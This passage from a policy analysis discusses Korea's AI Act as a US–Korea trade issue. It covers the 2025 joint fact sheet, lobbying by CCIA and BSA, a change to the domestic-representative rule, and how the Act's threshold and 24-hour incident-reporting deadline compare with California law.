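Korea's Act is also a trade matter because many of the companies it affects are American. In a November 2025 joint fact sheet, the two governments promised that US companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital regulation. The text mentions network fees and online platforms but not AI. The US government could still invoke it if Article 32 applied in practice only to American developers, as it probably does for now.

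Much of the direct pressure over the Act has come from industry. The trade associations CCIA and BSA, acting on behalf of American technology companies, made most of the requests described in earlier sections. The US government's advice to exporters is milder. The International Trade Administration calls the Act flexible compared with EU law and considers Korea an attractive market, partly because the Korean government combines regulation with support for industry.

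Korea has not exempted foreign companies, and its main concessions, the grace period and what MSIT calls "minimum regulation", apply to Korean companies too. One change specifically helped foreign companies. Under the draft decree, a company could have needed a domestic representative just because MSIT had asked it for documents after an incident, but the final decree dropped that ground. MSIT did not link the change to US pressure in its published explanation, and Korean start-ups also wanted lighter enforcement.

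Korea has a good reply to any complaint that its threshold is discriminatory, because California uses the same figure and a Korean model that reached it would be subject to the same duties as an American one. This argument may persuade American companies more than the Trump administration, which is also trying to limit state AI laws. The 24-hour deadline for incident reports will be harder to defend, because California gives the same companies 15 days in most cases.
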